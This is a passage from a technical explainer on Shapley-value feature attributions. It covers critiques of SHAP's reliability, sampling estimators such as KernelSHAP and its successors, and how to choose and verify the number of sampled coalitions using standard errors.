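The theorem assumes that the background data include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour near x with different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and their attributions do reveal the local behaviour.

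The theorem limits what a user can conclude from the output of a complete and linear attribution method. SHAP is both complete and linear, so Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is too broad.

The theorem concerns the worst possible models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions are more reliable for models that people actually train. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions showed the direction in which the output moved, or whether it moved much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and the model's plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing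 on images.

These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to advise a customer on what to change, but weaker evidence against using it to compare the customer with the background population, because none of the experiments tested that use.

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe what remains possible. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger ones, the user can simply run the model on altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, then n random queries within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability of at least

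1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 per cent. The cost rises steeply when several features can change together: for ten features, the researchers estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90 per cent.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem for offering no clear way forward. This criticism is only partly fair, given the advice to query the model directly. But each query answers only one question, so queries do not replace an attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributing the prediction to groups of features instead. It proves that when features are correlated, attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions, and that grouped attributions can succeed.

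### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva make a different objection to exact Shapley values. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature in no such set is irrelevant, and they argue that its attribution should be zero.

One of their examples has three yes-or-no features. The model returns x_2 if x_1 is 1, and x_3 if x_1 is 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0 guarantee that output whatever the value of x_3. So x_3 is irrelevant to this prediction, but its Shapley value is 1/8. The values for x_1 and x_2 are −1/4 and −3/8, so the total is −1/2, which equals the prediction of 0 minus the base value of 1/2.

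The 1/8 comes from coalitions in which x_1 is absent. If the third feature is the only one present, the average output rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because half of the inputs in the average have x_1 = 0, and the third feature decides the output for those. Conversely, a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0, as the first feature does at the input (1, 1, 1), where its contributions to different coalitions cancel.

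In these examples, the irrelevant feature still gets less than the relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva searched through functions of four yes-or-no features and found some where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features.

Two features are enough if the output is a quantity instead of a yes or no. Suppose a model returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it returns 4 if the second is 0 and 0 if the second is 1. At the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the prediction of 1. With all four inputs equally likely, the base value is 1.5, and the Shapley values are 0 for the first feature and −0.5 for the second.

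These examples are consistent with the axioms, which require a zero only for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. The irrelevant features do change the average output of some coalitions. The dispute is about what "no influence" should mean. An attribution of −0.5 for the second feature is reasonable if the user wants to know how each fact moved the expected output, but badly misleading if they want to know which facts determined this prediction.

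The critics discuss several objections to their counterexamples in their own papers. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objections that Shapley values have other definitions and that the examples come from a restricted set of classifiers. It answers that its definition is the established one, which Lundberg and Lee also used, and that there are many counterexamples. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) raises another objection, that the early examples treat class labels as numbers and average them. The two-feature model above avoids this problem because its output is already a quantity. How often trained models behave like the counterexamples is a separate question, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

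The critics have also changed their view of what is wrong. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that some coalitions should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributes the problem to the value functions and proposes simple changes to the SHAP software. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue for keeping Shapley values but redefining SHAP scores.

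A different value function removes the problem in the three-feature example. It sets v(S) to 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. At (1, 0, 1), the same Shapley formula then gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the irrelevant feature gets nothing. At (1, 1, 1), it gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so the first feature no longer gets zero. These attributions sum to 1, not to the prediction minus its average, so an analyst has to run the sum check with the new v.

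The drawback is that such values can be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva had warned that some models have fast algorithms for ordinary Shapley values but probably none for a version that respects relevance. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* acknowledges that its proposed value functions are at least as hard to compute as the earlier ones. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still describe the use of Shapley values in explainable AI as a prime example of "provable lack of rigor", and favour methods based on logic.

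## How does the error shrink as more coalitions are sampled?

Most Shapley estimators return the correct total no matter how few coalitions they sample, so an analyst can't use the total to measure sampling error. Halving that error generally takes four times as many samples. The initial error depends on the estimator and the model.

Sampling is necessary because explaining one prediction exactly usually requires running the model once per background row for each of the 2^d coalitions of d features. With 30 features and 100 background rows, that would take about 100 billion model runs.

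### Averaging over random orderings

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value but uses n random orderings of the features instead of all of them. For each ordering, it adds the features one at a time and evaluates v after each addition. It then averages each feature's marginal contributions across the orderings.

In the example of the three men, the first man contributes 5 dollars if he joins before the second man and 1 dollar if he joins after him. Both cases are equally likely, so the mean is 3. Every draw lies exactly 2 away from the mean, which makes the standard deviation 2. The variance of an average of n independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by n, so the standard deviation of the average, known as its *standard error*, is

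2 / √n

The standard error is 0.2 dollars at 100 orderings and 0.02 at 10,000. About 95 per cent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the right answer, so with 100 orderings the estimate for the first man will usually be between 2.6 and 3.4 dollars.

A ranking can be less reliable than the numbers it is based on. The two men's numbers always add up to 5, so a sampling error that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The standard error of the difference between them is therefore 4/√n, while the true difference is only 1 dollar. With ten orderings, the software ranks the second man above the first in about 17 per cent of runs. With 100, it does so in about 0.6 per cent.

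### Pairing each ordering with its reverse

*Paired sampling* evaluates each sampled ordering together with its reverse. If the first man joins before the second in one ordering, he joins after him in the other, so his two contributions are 5 and 1, which average to exactly 3. The coalitions that form along the reversed ordering are the complements of those along the original, so an estimator that samples coalitions directly can evaluate each coalition together with its complement.

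The 2025 paper *Shapley Values* proves that a single ordering and its reverse give exact Shapley values whenever features interact at most two at a time. The three men meet this condition because v is 5 if the first man is present, plus 4 if the second is, minus 4 if both are. The deduction of 4 applies to whichever of the first two men joins later, so each receives it once over the two orderings.

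Pairing helps less when three features interact. Suppose the men earn 6 dollars only if all three are present, so each has a Shapley value of 2. Whoever joins last gets the 6 dollars. Averaging over an ordering and its reverse gives 3 dollars to each man at the ends and nothing to the man in the middle. This average isn't exact, but its variance is half that of an average over two independent orderings.

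Pairing can even waste evaluations. Suppose the three men are a committee that needs a majority, with v equal to 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. The second man to join always decides the vote, and he is still second when the order is reversed. Both orderings therefore give each man the same contribution, so for the same number of evaluations, paired sampling has twice the variance of independent orderings.

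Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a general explanation. They split v into two parts:

- the even part, (v(S) + v(Sᶜ)) / 2, which is the same for a coalition S and its complement Sᶜ;
- the odd part, (v(S) − v(Sᶜ)) / 2, which changes sign between them.

Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The even part adds noise to an unpaired sample, and pairing removes that noise. In the committee example, the even part is always 1/2, so pairing has no noise to remove. Paired sampling was more accurate on every dataset the researchers tested, but they warn that this isn't guaranteed.

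### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orderings and estimates all the attributions together:

1. The software evaluates the empty and full coalitions, which fix the base value and the total.
2. It draws other coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to their kernel weights.
3. It evaluates v for each coalition drawn.
4. It finds the attributions that have the required total and best predict the sampled values. The prediction for a coalition is the base value plus the attributions of its members, and the software minimises the sum of the squared errors.

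The software draws coalitions in proportion to their weights, so the regression counts every draw equally. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, so the software is 70 times as likely to draw a particular coalition of one as a particular coalition of five. But there are 252 coalitions of five and only ten of one, so about 20 per cent of draws have one feature and 7 per cent have five.

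Very small samples can produce absurd results. If the software samples only two coalitions, the first man alone and the second man alone, the regression fits their 5 and 4 dollars exactly and gives the third man −4 dollars to keep the total at 5.

If a model only adds up separate effects, the regression is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions. Sampling error comes from interactions between features. A sum of separate attributions can't reproduce these interactions, so the best fit depends on which coalitions the software draws.

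Sampling coalitions has an advantage over sampling random orderings because each evaluation helps to estimate every attribution. In a random ordering, each coalition's value is used to calculate only two marginal contributions, those of the feature that has just joined and the feature that joins next.

Lundberg and Lee tested this advantage in 2017 by comparing KernelSHAP with LIME and with Shapley sampling values, which use separate samples for each feature. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all ten of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. For one feature in each tree, they repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

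KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than Shapley sampling for the same accuracy. LIME's values could differ substantially from the Shapley values, and more sampling would not correct that difference.

Results for two features in two trees are weak evidence for a general ranking. KernelSHAP was also run with a lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, which suits a tree that uses only 3 of its 100 inputs. Lundberg and Lee note that the gain was largest with this kind of regularisation.

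### Bias and variance

An estimator's variance measures how much its results scatter from run to run, and its bias is how far their average is from the right answer. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. In 2021, nobody knew whether KernelSHAP was biased or how fast its variance fell as more coalitions were sampled, so Covert and Lee built a second version that was easier to analyse.

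KernelSHAP solves its regression using two sets of averages, both calculated from the sampled coalitions. The first is how often each pair of features appears together. The second is the average of v over the draws for each feature, counting a draw as zero when the feature is absent. The first set doesn't depend on the model, so its exact values are easy to calculate in advance. Covert and Lee substituted those exact values and proved that the resulting estimator is unbiased, with a variance that falls in proportion to 1/n.

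Using exact values makes the estimate much worse. Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions from a census dataset, with 256 samples per run and 100 runs per prediction. The average variance was 0.0208 for the unbiased version, which uses the exact values, and 0.0007 for the original. The original's bias was zero to four decimal places.

A model without interactions shows why. If one feature happens to appear too often in the sample, this skews both sets of averages, and in the original version the two errors cancel. The unbiased version corrects only one set, so the error in the other distorts the attributions.

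Covert and Lee then compared how many samples each version needs for the same accuracy, with and without pairing. The fastest version on each dataset counts as 1:

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
| Unbiased, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Original | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
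| Original, paired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pairing makes the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average, but the speedup ranges from 2.5 times for a logistic regression on breast cancer data to nearly 14 times for a boosted-tree model of credit risk. The average may overstate the gain, because Covert and Lee's published algorithm counts a coalition and its complement as one sample, although they require two evaluations. If the table uses the same count, pairing reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of about 4.5 on average.

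### The convergence rate of KernelSHAP

For the original KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee had only experimental evidence that the variance falls as 1/n, where n is the number of samples. They multiplied the variance by n and found that the product stayed roughly constant as n grew.

*Shapley Values* supplies the proof. For large n, the error of sampled KernelSHAP follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a covariance matrix of

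J⁻¹ I J⁻¹ / n

The matrix J depends only on how the software draws coalitions. The matrix I also contains the squared differences between v and its best fit by a sum of separate attributions. The variance therefore falls as 1/n, and the typical error as 1/√n, as Covert and Lee had conjectured. The formula also gives the size of the error for a particular model, and an analyst can estimate both matrices from the coalitions already sampled.

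The paper also concludes that the estimator is not unbiased, though on a technicality. An unlucky sample might consist of the same coalition drawn again and again. The regression then has no unique solution, so the estimator has no well-defined average. In the paper's experiments, the measured bias was negligible.

One of those experiments used four features and a value function that multiplies their effects. Over 1,000 runs, the scatter of the estimates matched the formula closely even at the smallest sample size, 256. But four features form only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so 256 draws cover each one many times. The match therefore doesn't show that the formula is accurate with 256 draws when there are thirty features.

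The 1/√n rate also assumes that the software draws coalitions independently and may draw the same one twice. The SHAP library avoids much of this repetition by evaluating every coalition of a given size once, when its budget is large enough. Its error can then fall faster than 1/√n, and reaches zero once the library has evaluated every coalition.

The paper proves that, for large n, a sample of n pairs of coalitions never has a larger variance than a sample of n single coalitions. But the pairs require twice as many evaluations, so the proof doesn't show that pairing helps when the number of evaluations is fixed. In the committee example, the second coalition in each pair also adds nothing to KernelSHAP's regression.

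The choice between orderings and KernelSHAP also depends on whether one compares their precision per sampled pair or per model evaluation. In a ten-feature example, one ordering and its reverse gave a more precise estimate than one pair of coalitions. But the orderings need about 20 evaluations and the coalitions need 2, and KernelSHAP was more precise per evaluation.

Orderings have an advantage when some features don't interact with the rest. The paper's example has five features, and the first two interact only with each other. A single ordering and its reverse gave the first feature's exact Shapley value, −0.8153, while KernelSHAP with 100 random samples gave −0.8593. KernelSHAP fits all the attributions together, so interactions among the other three features can add error to the estimates for the first two. The orderings were no better for those other three features. For the fourth,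 they gave 1.4810, when the correct value was 0.5998.

### Leverage SHAP, PolySHAP and OddSHAP

Later estimators keep the regression but change either which coalitions the software samples or what it fits to them. Leverage SHAP changes the sampling. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, argue that KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are only a rule of thumb, and instead use *leverage scores*, which measure how much each coalition can influence the fit. To sample by these scores, the software chooses a coalition size, with every size equally likely, and then chooses the members at random. With 100 features, KernelSHAP draws a coalition of one feature in nearly 10 per cent of cases and a coalition of fifty in about 0.4 per cent. Leverage SHAP draws each size about 1 per cent of the time and adjusts the weights in the regression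 to compensate.

Their theorem applies to samples of limited size, not only to very large ones. For d features, a number of evaluations in the order of

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

is enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that the weighted squared error of the fit is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. Doubling the number of features therefore slightly more than doubles the budget. The guarantee is relative, however. If strong interactions mean that even the true Shapley values fit the coalitions badly, the theorem allows correspondingly large errors in the attributions. Musco and Witter note that later work proved guarantees of this type for KernelSHAP too. In their experiments, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP, with the largest gains when the budget was small for the number of features.

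*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for groups of features to the regression, then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. For the three men, it would fit 5 for the first man, 4 for the second, 0 for the third and −4 for the first two together. Splitting the −4 equally between the first two gives 3, 2 and 0. The estimates converge to the exact Shapley values whichever groups the analyst includes, even if the model has interactions outside those groups.

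The researchers also found that, with paired samples, adding terms for every pair of features gives the same attributions as ordinary KernelSHAP, provided the sample is large enough for the bigger regression to have a unique solution. PolySHAP therefore improves on paired KernelSHAP only when it includes terms for groups of three or more features. The regression needs more coalitions than terms, and while 20 features form 1,140 groups of three, 100 features form 161,700. With 60 or more features, the experiments could include only a few of these groups, so the gains were modest.

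Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built the OddSHAP estimator from their result about odd and even parts. It fits only the odd part, using terms for groups with an odd number of features. It selects the groups by first fitting boosted decision trees to the sampled coalitions and picking out the strongest interactions. By default, it uses one term for every ten evaluations. OddSHAP, too, converges to the exact values.

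Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods at about 100 evaluations per feature. They included RegressionMSR, which fits boosted trees to the coalitions and then corrects for the trees' errors. The table gives mean squared errors relative to Leverage SHAP, calculated from their results. A dash means they reported no result.

| Model explained | Features | Random orderings | Leverage SHAP | PolySHAP, groups up to three | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
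|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 14 | 8.1 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Property valuation | 15 | 16 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| Image classification | 16 | 3.4 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 3.4 | 1 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Health survey | 79 | 5.6 | 1 | – | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime rates | 101 | 3.6 | 1 | – | 0.75 | 0.17 |

If the squared error falls as 1/n, random orderings would need roughly 3 to 16 times as many evaluations as Leverage SHAP to match its error. OddSHAP beat Leverage SHAP on every model, but RegressionMSR was slightly better than OddSHAP on the two neural networks, the sentiment and image models. The other four models are boosted trees, which probably favours estimators that fit trees. Below ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips its regression and returns the attributions of its fitted trees, so the table doesn't apply there.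 Teal Witter co-authored the methods in the last four columns, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

### What makes an attribution hard to estimate

The standard error depends on how many samples the software draws and how much they vary, not on the number of possible coalitions, which is 2^d for d features. The benchmark used about 11,000 evaluations for the crime model, which has more than 10^30 coalitions. More features still require more evaluations, because each ordering needs about d evaluations and a regression needs at least d − 1 pairs of coalitions. For a given accuracy, the number of evaluations grows roughly in proportion to d if adding features doesn't change how much the contributions vary.

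For a given number of random orderings, the error depends on the spread of a feature's marginal contributions. If they all lie within a range of width r, their standard deviation is at most r/2. Suppose the number of children changes a customer's loan by between 0 and 600 dollars, depending on which other features are present. The standard deviation is then at most 300 dollars, so 100 orderings give a standard error of at most 30 dollars. The first man's contributions are always at one end of his range or the other, so his standard deviation is the largest that range allows.

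Interactions between features cause this spread. Without them, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, and one ordering gives the exact answer. With pairing, interactions between two features add no error, so the spread depends on the strength of interactions among three or more. The importance of these larger interactions varies by type of model. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues also tested a method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. Its squared error was about 2 per cent of Leverage SHAP's on the breast cancer trees, but about 21 times as large as Leverage SHAP's on the film-review network. The researchers confirmed that neural networks do have interactions among five or more features.

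The hardest features to estimate are those that contribute a lot but rarely. Suppose a bank lends 1,000 dollars only if ten conditions all hold, and an absent feature counts as a failed condition. Each feature's Shapley value is 100 dollars, but in any one ordering the last feature gets all 1,000 and the others get nothing. In 20 random orderings, a given feature has a 12 per cent chance of never coming last, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the ten is 79 per cent. A feature that never comes last has a recorded contribution of zero in every ordering, so its attribution and its estimated standard error are both zero. An analyst who relied on that standard error would conclude that the estimate was exact.

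## How many coalitions are enough?

A sample of coalitions is large enough when its sampling error is too small to change the decision that depends on the attribution. Some decisions depend only on the sign of one number, while others depend on a ranking or a dollar amount, so the right sample size can differ greatly even for the same model and customer.

Suppose the bank's model has thirty features, and each feature's marginal contribution has a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars across random orderings. After n orderings, each attribution has a standard error of 2,000/√n dollars. The difference between two attributions has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, if their errors are independent. The table shows how many orderings the analyst needs to answer four questions, allowing a margin of two standard errors.

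| Question | Largest acceptable standard error | Orderings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does a feature with an attribution of 500 dollars really raise the loan? | 250 dollars | 64 |
| Does the tenth feature, at 500 dollars, belong in the top ten ahead of the eleventh, at 100? | 200 dollars for the difference | 200 |
| Does a feature at 500 dollars rank above one at 400? | 50 dollars for the difference | 3,200 |
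| What is a feature's attribution, to within 50 dollars? | 25 dollars | 6,400 |

A complete ranking can require far more orderings than any of these, because the closest pair of features determines the sample size. Separating two features that are 10 dollars apart would take 320,000 orderings, so it is usually more sensible to report them as tied.

Two standard errors are enough for one question, but with thirty features, one or two attributions will typically fall outside that margin by chance. If the decision depends on all thirty, three standard errors are safer, but keeping the margin the same width then takes 2.25 times as many orderings.

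### A stopping rule and a forecast

Covert and Lee proposed a general rule for analysts who don't want to set a separate tolerance for every question. The software stops sampling when

largest standard error < t × (largest attribution − smallest attribution)

where t is a small fraction, such as 0.01. The rule therefore measures sampling error against the range of the attributions. Because the variance falls as 1/n, the analyst can also forecast the number of samples needed:

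N = (1/t²) × (largest per-sample standard deviation / range)²

The per-sample standard deviation is the standard error multiplied by √n, so a short first run is enough to estimate it. If the standard deviation is 0.4 and the attributions have a range of 0.8, the forecast for t = 0.01 is 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500 samples. The standard error would then be 0.4/50 = 0.008, which is 1 per cent of the range. For t = 0.05, the forecast is 100 samples.

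Covert and Lee tested the forecast on a prediction from census data, with t = 0.005. Early forecasts tended to be too high, but their bias and scatter shrank as samples accumulated. It is therefore worth updating the forecast during the run.

The rule can stop sampling too early to rank the features reliably if one or two of them have very large attributions. For example, if the bank's attributions run from −1,900 to 7,400 dollars, the range is 9,300 dollars, and t = 0.01 allows a standard error of 1% of that, or 93 dollars. That is small enough to establish the sign of a 500-dollar attribution. But if two features have attributions of 500 and 400 dollars, the standard error of their difference could be about 130 dollars, which is more than the 100-dollar difference.

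The rule can also fail to stop. In the earlier example of a loan that requires ten conditions, every feature has a Shapley value of exactly 100 dollars, so the true range is zero. The estimated range is only sampling error, and it shrinks as fast as the standard error. Adding an absolute tolerance, such as 25 dollars, solves this.

### Estimating the standard error

With random orderings, the software can calculate a standard error from the marginal contributions it has already recorded. KernelSHAP fits a single regression and doesn't record marginal contributions, so the analyst needs another way to estimate how much its attributions would vary between samples of coalitions.

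The most direct way to check whether a run used enough coalitions is to repeat it with new random seeds. The standard deviation of each attribution across the runs estimates its standard error in a single run. That estimate is uncertain by about 24 per cent with ten runs and 35 per cent with five. Averaging the runs also improves the attributions, since the average of ten runs has about a third of the standard error of one.

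The analyst should use the same background rows in every run, so that the spread reflects only the choice of coalitions. The analyst should also check that the runs differ. If the software resets its random seed at the start of each call, ten runs will give identical results and the standard error will appear to be zero.

Covert and Lee suggest a cheaper method that needs only one long run. While the software collects n samples, it also solves the regression separately for small batches of m samples. The variance between the batches, multiplied by m/n, estimates the variance of the full run. Suppose an attribution has a standard deviation of 30 dollars across batches of 500 samples. For a full run of 10,000 samples, the standard error is about

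30 × √(500/10,000) = 6.7 dollars

This takes no extra model evaluations, but the batches must not be too small. With thirty features, batches only slightly larger than the minimum of 29 pairs can give erratic estimates, which make the full run look much less accurate than it is.

The *bootstrap* also reuses coalitions that the software has already evaluated. It draws a new sample of the same size from them, with replacement, and refits the regression. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the resulting attributions estimates their standard error. If the original run used paired sampling, the bootstrap should draw whole pairs, since splitting them brings back the noise that pairing removed.

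An ordinary bootstrap becomes unreliable when the sample contains a large share of all possible coalitions. Aanes (2026) points out in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* that the bootstrap can report a sampling error even after the software has evaluated every coalition and no sampling error remains. This happens because each resample omits some coalitions and counts others more than once.

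Aanes sets out the conditions for a valid bootstrap when coalitions are sampled without replacement. If a coalition has probability π of entering the original sample, the number of times it appears in a bootstrap sample should have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 − π. An ordinary bootstrap gives a variance close to 1 whatever the value of π, so it overstates the standard error, by a factor of about 1.4 for a simple random sample of half the coalitions and about 3 for a sample of 90 per cent.

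The problem can arise even when the sample is a tiny fraction of all coalitions. For example, some versions of KernelSHAP always include every single-feature coalition, so the inclusion probability π is 1 for those coalitions and the bootstrap should not resample them.

Aanes also changed how KernelSHAP draws coalitions so that it never draws the same one twice. With ten features, 1,000 draws in the original method reach only about 410 of the 1,022 coalitions on average, because the same small and large coalitions keep coming up. The new method calculates how many coalitions of each size to include, giving more weight to the sizes that matter most in the regression. It then picks that many at random within each size and adds their complements.

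Aanes compared the existing doubled half bootstrap with a new symmetric bootstrap, both designed for this kind of sampling. In two simulation studies with life-expectancy data, the symmetric bootstrap performed at least as well. The attributions were about as accurate as those from an improved KernelSHAP in shapr, an R package that estimates conditional Shapley values and can sample coalitions with replacement. The new method's main benefit is therefore that it makes valid standard errors easier to obtain. In shapr too, the error should vanish once the sample includes every coalition.

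### Why a flat curve proves little

A common but unreliable informal test is to plot the attributions against the number of samples and stop when the curve becomes flat. Once there are many samples, each new one has little weight in the running average, so the average barely moves even when it is still some way from the right answer.

Suppose a feature's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 1. Going from 10,000 to 10,100 samples typically moves the plotted average by about 0.001, but the standard error is still about 0.01, ten times as large.

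If the software records the average at equal intervals, the typical change between the last two of T checkpoints is

standard error / √(T − 1)

After 26 checkpoints, the change from one checkpoint to the next is a fifth of the standard error. Checking every minute instead of every hour makes the changes about eight times smaller, so the curve looks even flatter, but the estimate is no more accurate.

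Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues used this test in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which examines neural networks that make predictions from databases with several linked tables. They compared four ways of scoring how much each column influences the predictions overall, including random orderings and KernelSHAP. For random orderings, the software saved its estimates every hour, and they stopped the run when the plot of hourly changes "visibly flattens out". The software calculated its averages with an algorithm that can also track the variance, so they could have computed a standard error with almost no extra work.

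This choice affects one of Levi-Yosefi and colleagues' conclusions. Random orderings and KernelSHAP often agreed on the most important columns but frequently disagreed further down the rankings. The team cites its convergence plots as evidence that too little sampling was not the cause, and attributes the disagreement to differences in how the methods work. But both methods are meant to estimate the same Shapley values from the same value function, so their results must converge as the samples grow if both are implemented correctly. A lasting disagreement means that at least one still has a large sampling error or that one is estimating something else.

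The second explanation is possible here. According to the paper, KernelSHAP draws most of its coalitions with probabilities proportional to their kernel weights, but the paper's regression formula applies the same weights again. If the code does this too, the weights count twice, and the attributions will generally converge to numbers that are not Shapley values.

The top of the ranking is more trustworthy than the rest because the gaps between columns are larger there, so ordering them takes less precision. Further down, Levi-Yosefi and colleagues treated columns as tied only if their scores were within 1 per cent of the method's range. A ranking this fine needs standard errors well below 1 per cent of the range, which is stricter than Covert and Lee's rule with t = 0.01. The researchers also report that KernelSHAP converged a median of 37 times faster than random orderings. That figure,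 too, depends on when someone judged a curve to be flat, so it doesn't compare the two methods at equal accuracy.

### Comparing a run with a larger one

Another common test is to treat a larger run as the right answer and measure how far a smaller run is from it. The result depends on whether the two runs share samples.

Suppose an analyst checks the error of a 512-sample average by comparing it with a 1,024-sample average. If the larger run includes the first 512 samples, the two averages share much of the same error, which cancels in the comparison. The typical difference between them is then 71 per cent of the smaller run's typical error, so that run looks more accurate than it is. If the runs use separate samples, the errors of both contribute to the difference, which rises to 122 per cent of the smaller run's typical error and makes that run look less accurate than it is.

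*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits language models that answer a question with probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. For ten inputs, Delaunay ran KernelSHAP on the words of the input with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 coalitions and compared each ranking of the words with the one from 1,024. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

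| Coalitions | Multiple-choice questions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.668 | 0.632 |
| 256 | 0.794 | 0.724 |
| 512 | 0.842 | 0.814 |

Even with a correlation of 0.842, about one pair of words in six is in the opposite order between the two runs, if the attributions are roughly normally distributed. Delaunay concludes that 256 coalitions are enough to make audits of several models twice as fast. That may be reasonable for averages over many inputs, but it is risky for explaining a single answer. At 256 coalitions, between a fifth and a quarter of the words in the top 20 per cent were not in the top 20 per cent of the larger run.

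The paper doesn't say whether the smaller runs reused coalitions from the run of 1,024, but a rough calculation suggests that they didn't. Suppose each word's attribution has an error of similar size, which shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of coalitions. Given the correlation of 0.842 at 512 coalitions, separate samples should produce about 0.67 at 128 and 0.77 at 256, while shared samples should produce about 0.51 and 0.67. The reported values, 0.668 and 0.794, are much closer to those expected from separate samples, and the results for yes-or-no questions show the same pattern. This is weak evidence because there are only ten inputs, but checking the code would settle the question.

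Under the same assumptions, the ranking from 512 coalitions would correlate with the exact ranking at about 0.89 if the samples were separate, but only about 0.65 if they were shared.

Even with separate samples, agreement with a larger run of the same method measures only stability. Leave-one-out involves no random sampling, so its correlation with itself would always be 1, however misleading its attributions were. LIME's rankings also came closer to those from its own larger run as Delaunay added samples, but its values do not generally converge to Shapley values.

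A better reference uses a new seed and at least ten times as many samples, so its own error inflates the measured error by only about 5 per cent. For a small model, the exact Shapley values are an even better reference.

### Default budgets

By default, the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP evaluates 2M + 2,048 coalitions, where M is the number of features. It takes 2M coalitions to evaluate each feature on its own and each set that leaves out just one feature. That leaves 2,048 for all other coalitions, whether the model has thirty features or a thousand.

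The default setting covers every coalition for models with up to eleven features. It allows about 70 coalitions per feature for a model with 30 features, 22 for one with 100 and 4 for one with 1,000. Users whose models have the most features therefore tend to get the least accurate results unless they change the setting.

Researchers often choose a fixed number too. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues' largest database had 140 columns, for which SHAP's formula gives 2,328 coalitions. They rounded this up to 3,000 and used it for every database, which gave the largest about 21 coalitions per column. Delaunay used at most 512 coalitions for the main explanations. One of the invented medical notes in that audit has about 55 words, so 512 coalitions is roughly nine per word.

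A formula based only on the number of features can't account for interactions, which determine how much the estimates vary. Suppose three models have thirty features each, and their ratios of per-sample standard deviation to range are 0.1, 0.5 and 3. With t = 0.01, Covert and Lee's forecast is 100 samples for the first, 2,500 for the second and 90,000 for the third. A default of about 2,100 would be far more than the first model needs, slightly too few for the second and far too few for the third.

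The ratio can also vary between predictions from the same model. Explaining a prediction may take many more samples for a customer who barely meets several of the bank's conditions than for one who is far from every threshold. A number of samples that worked for a typical customer can therefore be too small for the customers whose explanations matter most.

### A procedure for choosing the number

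1. **State the decision.** Write down what the attribution has to establish, such as the sign of one feature or the members of the top five, and the largest standard error that would still settle it. Use the model's own units.
2. **Avoid sampling if possible.** With eleven features or fewer, evaluate every coalition. For a tree-based model, use TreeSHAP.
3. **Fix everything except the coalitions.** Use the same model, input, output scale and background rows throughout. In SHAP, also turn off the default that keeps only ten features, because the zeros it produces can look perfectly stable. Use paired sampling if the software offers it.
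4. **Run a pilot.** Run KernelSHAP ten times with different seeds, and check that the results differ. Calculate the standard deviation of each attribution across the runs. For a ranking or a top set, calculate the difference between the two features in each run and take the standard deviation of those differences, because the errors of two attributions are often related.
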